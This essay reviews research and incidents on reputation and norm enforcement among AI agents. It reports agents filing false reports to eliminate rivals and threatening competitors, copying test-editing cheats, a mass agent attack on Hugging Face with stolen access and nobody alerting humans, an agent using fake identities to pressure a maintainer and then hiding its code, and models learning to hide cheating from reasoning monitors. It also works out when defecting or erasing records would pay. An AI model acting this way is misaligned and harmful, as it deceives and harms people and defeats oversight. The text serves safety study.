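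An agent that has no concern for others can still benefit from understanding how they judge. Learning to manage a reputation is hard, according to Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, because an act changes what many third parties think before it affects the agent's own payoff. Standard learning programs ended up acting the same way whatever the partner's reputation. A program that modelled how others formed and used their opinions learned to tell partners apart, and it reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. It learned to cooperate because the population it faced rewarded cooperation. An agent with the same skill would presumably find the weak points of a population with worse rules.

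### People's cooperation with machines

An AI agent has no reason to protect its reputation among people unless they treat it better for behaving well. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. It cites a 2019 experiment with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage once people knew they were playing with bots.

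Researchers call people's reluctance to cooperate with machines the machine penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) studied it with 1,152 participants. Before each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, participants exchanged messages with a partner, and they knew whether the partner was a machine. Some of the AI agents were selfish, some always cooperated, and some were "fair", meaning they balanced their own interests against the common good while slightly favouring their own.

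People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and with the agents that always cooperated. Participants were split over whether to return the constant cooperation or exploit it.

This weakens one part of L. People may take advantage of an AI that treats them well unconditionally, so it would lose less by treating them badly. The experiment used older models and small stakes, but it suggests that people may need to learn to reward AIs for good conduct if they want their approval to influence how AIs behave.

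### What the games hold fixed

In all these experiments, the agents were close to equals. Some reasoned better than others, but they could all take the same actions and do one another similar harm. None could do well outside their group. RepuNet's agents could cut off a partner, but they still needed to find another in the same group.

The results might have been different if players could leave the game and earn points elsewhere. In CoopEval's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, steady cooperation earns 10 points. A player that defected once and then left would beat that if it could earn more than 1.75 points a round elsewhere. The models that chose to cooperate because they reasoned it would earn more points would then have had the same reason to defect.

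The agents also could not alter the records. In CoopEval, the software that ran the game supplied the histories, which were always correct. In ALIGN, agents could lie in their messages, but they could not delete what others had written, block a message or return under a new name. If a defection in CoopEval led others to defect against the player permanently, the player would gain 1 point and lose 1 in each of about four later rounds. A player that could keep more than three-quarters of its defections out of the record would therefore profit from them on average.

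## Whether AI agents police one another or abuse the means

If people are too slow or too few to watch highly capable agents, other AI agents could do it. They work at the same speed as the agents they would watch, and gossip among language models already sustains cooperation in donation games. But they have to be willing to report real violations, and they must not invent violations to get rid of competitors.

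### Reporting a rival

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated settings. In one, agents advertise products on social media and compete for the votes of simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and users choose the better answer. In the third, fishing companies share a lake where the fish grow back unless the companies catch too many. Each setting has rules based on real ones, such as Meta's ban on deceptive advertising, and each simulation lasts 15 rounds.

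Half of the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers produced some of the bad ones by training a language model on harmful medical advice or insecure code. Neither subject was related to advertising or fishing, but Betley and colleagues found with GPT-4o that such training can lead to much wider misconduct. Other bad agents had ordinary training and instructions to win at all costs. Any agent could report another, and under the simplest rule the platform immediately removed every reported agent. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

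The badly trained agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones, for instance by making up customer endorsements. In the social media and chatbot settings, a much larger share of their reports were false than of the good agents' reports, although their training had never mentioned reporting. As a result, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In rare cases, bad agents also threatened competitors or tried to get others to file reports.

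False reports benefit the reporter in these two settings because removing any competitor helps it equally, whether or not that competitor broke a rule. Suppose 64 users each have one vote and 16 agents share the votes equally, so that each gets 4. If reports remove eight of the agents, the remaining eight get 8 votes each. An agent loses nothing by reporting, so a selfish agent should report every competitor.

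In the fishery, the same badly trained agents filed mostly accurate reports. They cared no more about the truth than before, but accurate reports now served their own interests. Suppose nine companies each catch 10 fish per round and a tenth catches 40. Removing the tenth saves 40 fish per round for the others, while removing any other company saves only 10. So even a company that wants to overfish gains most by reporting one that already does.

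That accuracy did not hold when the researchers instructed agents to win aggressively. Those agents made so many false reports that most companies were gone within three rounds. People also spread more false gossip when they compete for reputation, but a false rumour rarely removes its victim at once.

### Making false reports expensive

An obvious improvement is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a language model with less than 1% as many parameters as the agents do this, and it helped in all twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. But a liar whose report failed the check lost nothing and could try again in the next round.

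The researchers then tried removing any agent whose report failed the check. This discouraged lying, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake or that the checker had misjudged. Their next step was to give each agent a reliability score,

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that proved valid and f the number that proved false. A new agent starts at two thirds, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. Reports from agents with lower scores count for less, so several have to accumulate against the same target before anyone looks into them.

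An agent can protect this score by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its score is 12/23, or 0.52, and two of its reports are still enough to trigger a check. To prevent this, Ye and Steinhardt made each false report count for more than the one before:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

If k is 3, the agent with ten true and ten false reports now scores 0.07, and it would need to make ten reports to trigger a check. An honest agent with ten true reports and one mistake scores 0.75.

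The table shows how well each rule separated good agents from bad ones that had learned from harmful advice or insecure code. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means roughly that it removed bad agents at twice the rate of good ones.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone an agent reports | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
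| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false accusers did worse than chance in the chatbot setting. The best rule removed half as many rule-keepers as the simplest rule when both removed the same share of rule-breakers.

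No rule was best in all 12 combinations, but escalating penalties came first or second in 11. They did worse than the plain reliability score in the fishery, presumably because most reports there were accurate and the harsher penalties fell mainly on mistakes. When the researchers explicitly told bad agents to use reports as a weapon, removing false accusers worked best, since those agents lied so often that they were soon removed. A platform that does not know what kind of bad agents it will face would do better with escalating penalties.

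These results suggest that a weak checker can help police much stronger agents if other agents tell it where to look. But the bad agents never attacked the checker, though Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might. Removed agents also could not return. An agent that could return under a new name would start again with a score of two thirds, so the scheme depends on the lasting identities that registries are meant to provide. The simulations treated each agent as either good or bad, but a real agent might report honestly for months and then lie once, when it had the most to gain.

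### When a teammate cheats

Agents can also influence one another without a formal way to report violations. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested this in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* by teaming three copies of the same model with a fourth agent that followed a script. Each copy had to write a short program that would pass five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions. For example, a program for recognising leap years had to treat 1900 as a leap year, although it wasn't one. A copy could pass all five tests only by cheating, such as by writing in the wrong answer for 1900 or changing the test.

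The experiment involved 1,260 agents from seven models. In some teams, a scripted agent told the others that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others, it said that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing. When the scripted agent was silent, 62.9% of the other agents cheated, compared with 66.2% after the confession and 55.7% after the honest message. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that had heard the confession justified it by claiming that cheating was normal, compared with 3.4% of those whose scripted teammate had said nothing.

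The scripted agent's message affected only the models whose behavior was not already fixed. In earlier work with the same seven models, two had never cheated and one had always cheated. A teammate's example, good or bad, may therefore have little effect on an agent that consistently cheats or consistently does not.

Ozer and colleagues also told half of the teams that a human auditor would read their chat. The researchers expected this to discourage agents from discussing their tasks, which the instructions forbade. Instead, agents discussed them twice as often. People usually break fewer rules when they know someone is watching, but an observer may not have the same effect on AI agents.

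Exposing a violation can help it spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents similar programming tasks and a shared record of their teammates' work. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents that saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Those agents could see from the record that the group disapproved, but they could also see code that passed the test.

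Warnings from honest agents worked better. When agents could see one cheater's work, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 cheated after one warning, and 2 of 80 cheated after two. The warnings named the faulty test and repeated the rule. But they had to come before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When the record already had that label, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when it had no label.

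Vaid also placed 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours. One agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest work. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating when those 64 stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. In these networks, a minority could limit the spread of cheating without punishing anyone, but Vaid had programmed that minority to post the warnings.

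Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did, so the result does not show that one company has solved the problem.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills in which many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed account of what they said to one another is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced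 AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

The agents wanted to pass their impossible tasks by fooling the program that would score them, and most joined the attack in the hope of learning how it worked. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days and developed many of the practices that human groups use to keep order. An agent could claim a piece of work, veto a plan or ask the others to hold off. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign their messages so that others could check who had written them.

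These practices often worked. When an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, another hesitated to replace the file because it wasn't the owner. It looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other agents followed the rules without serving their purpose. One gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied in time.

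METR noticed none of the free riding that usually undermines public goods. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail those tasks. Others pressured those who hesitated. One agent that tried to delay a promised experiment received a message telling it to honour its commitment, because its own task was already lost and the results would help hundreds of others. It reasoned about fairness and decided to go ahead, though METR is not certain that it ran the experiment.

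The agents therefore had working norms and held one another to them without formal punishment, but those norms protected the group and its project. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, and here reminders and appeals to the common good supported a rule of helping one another cheat. Their behaviour is close to what Byrnes fears from an AI that cares more about other AIs' approval than about ours, although nobody knows whether these agents cared about approval or were imitating people who do. One OpenAI researcher pointed to a simpler explanation, that training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in some situations.

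### Who objected

Some agents objected. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen access. A third asked the group for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a fourth vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. So an ethical veto could restrain an agent even in a group that was breaking into a company.

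Such cases were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Many wrote in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it would continue anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it." In Vaid's experiments, too, seeing other agents cheat made agents much more likely to cheat.

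None of the agents told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it. They decided that it was not their job or that they had no way to reach anyone, and METR saw no sign that they looked for a way. Some instead posted their concerns on the message board, where they were reporting to the same group they were concerned about.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one OpenAI research model, so their decisions to stay silent were far from independent. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been less than one in 100,000. A group that relied on AI agents to police one another would need models with different training and an obvious way for them to reach a person.

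The investigation itself relied on one AI model to judge others. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description. The copy that summarised the case did not make the deception clear, and a second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious.

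METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but cannot rule out that it lied or gave a misleading picture. The small number of agents found to have objected or considered telling a human therefore depends partly on what the model pointed out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

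### A maintainer who refused

Later that month, agents used the means of reputation against a person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a hacking challenge with open internet access. In 10 of 122 attempts, agents took actions that the test did not call for against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

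In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. To the maintainer, the one agent would have looked like several people who agreed. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

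The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment, where it could do no damage. AISI knows of no real-world harm, but reports that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance and could easily have been different. Agents can create new identities faster than people can investigate them, so a defence that depends on one careful person may not last.

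Another agent offered on a public website to work with others on the same challenge. It left instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. An account can therefore outlast the agent that opened it, and a later agent can inherit a good reputation it did nothing to earn.

These agents worked under unusual conditions. AISI had switched off some of the safety filters that normally block hacking, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they could have succeeded within them. AISI does not know how far the agents realised they were dealing with real people. If an agent thought the maintainer was part of a simulation, its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real.

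### Where the penalties fell

After these incidents, people shut the agents down. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. GitHub, the website where the agent had submitted its code, helped remove what the agent had left behind. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

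Shutting down an agent stops that agent, but it deters others only if they know about the shutdown and care. OpenAI had already paused some tests in early July, after agents using an earlier message board caused an outage. The company erased the old messages and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, new agents had begun leaving one another messages. They had no memory of the shutdown, so it could not have deterred them.

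Even an agent that knows about shutdowns may have little to lose. Each of OpenAI's agents had a limited budget and would stop running when the budget ran out. Agents near that point were the easiest to recruit for dangerous experiments, especially if they believed they had already ruined their chance of passing. Both s and L in the deterrence condition are close to zero for such an agent. Salib and Goldstein's AI that expects its owner to delete it is in the same position.

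The organisations faced the more lasting consequences. OpenAI invited outside investigators, who published a detailed report on its agents' misconduct. AISI used to allow internet access by default in this kind of exercise, but now has to justify it for each test. It also plans to ask METR for an outside review. AISI has lost some confidence in the models too. Before the incident, it was not sure that models with safety training needed to be told not to manipulate people.

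Penalties for developers can work even if the agents feel nothing, because a developer can spend money on preventing the next incident. Suppose better safeguards would cost a company $10 million and reduce the chance of a serious incident from 20% to 5%. The company has a financial reason to buy them only if an incident would cost it at least $67 million, since 15% of $67 million is about $10 million. If outsiders find out about only half of all incidents, each one they discover would have to cost the company twice as much, or about $133 million.

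Both incidents became public in such detail partly because the organisations cooperated, and a heavier penalty could discourage that. Suppose a company loses $20 million if it discloses an incident. If it hides the incident, it has a 25% chance of being exposed and losing $60 million. The expected cost of hiding is then $15 million, so the company hides the incident. Disclosure would be the better choice only if being exposed cost the company more than $80 million. METR writes that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions while drafting the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

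A developer also has to know how to change its agents' behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the conduct it described. Penalising cheating during training would direct the punishment at the agents themselves, but it may not stop the cheating. Vaid cites research in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and training penalised any sign of cheating. Under strong pressure to score well, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. A company that faces heavy penalties for every incident that comes to light could unintentionally train its agents to be better at not getting caught.
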